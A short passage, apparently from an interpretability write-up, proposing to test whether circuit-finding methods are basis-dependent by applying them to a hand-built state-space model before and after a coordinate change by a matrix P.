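Researchers could directly test whether a circuit-finding method depends on the state's coordinates by using an SSM with a known mechanism. Terzić and colleagues show how to write one by hand, in which each possible situation has its own entry in the state and each input moves the activity to the entry for the next situation. Researchers could apply the method to this model before and after changing the state's coordinates with a matrix P. Since both versions compute the same outputs, a reliable method should recover the same mechanism from each.
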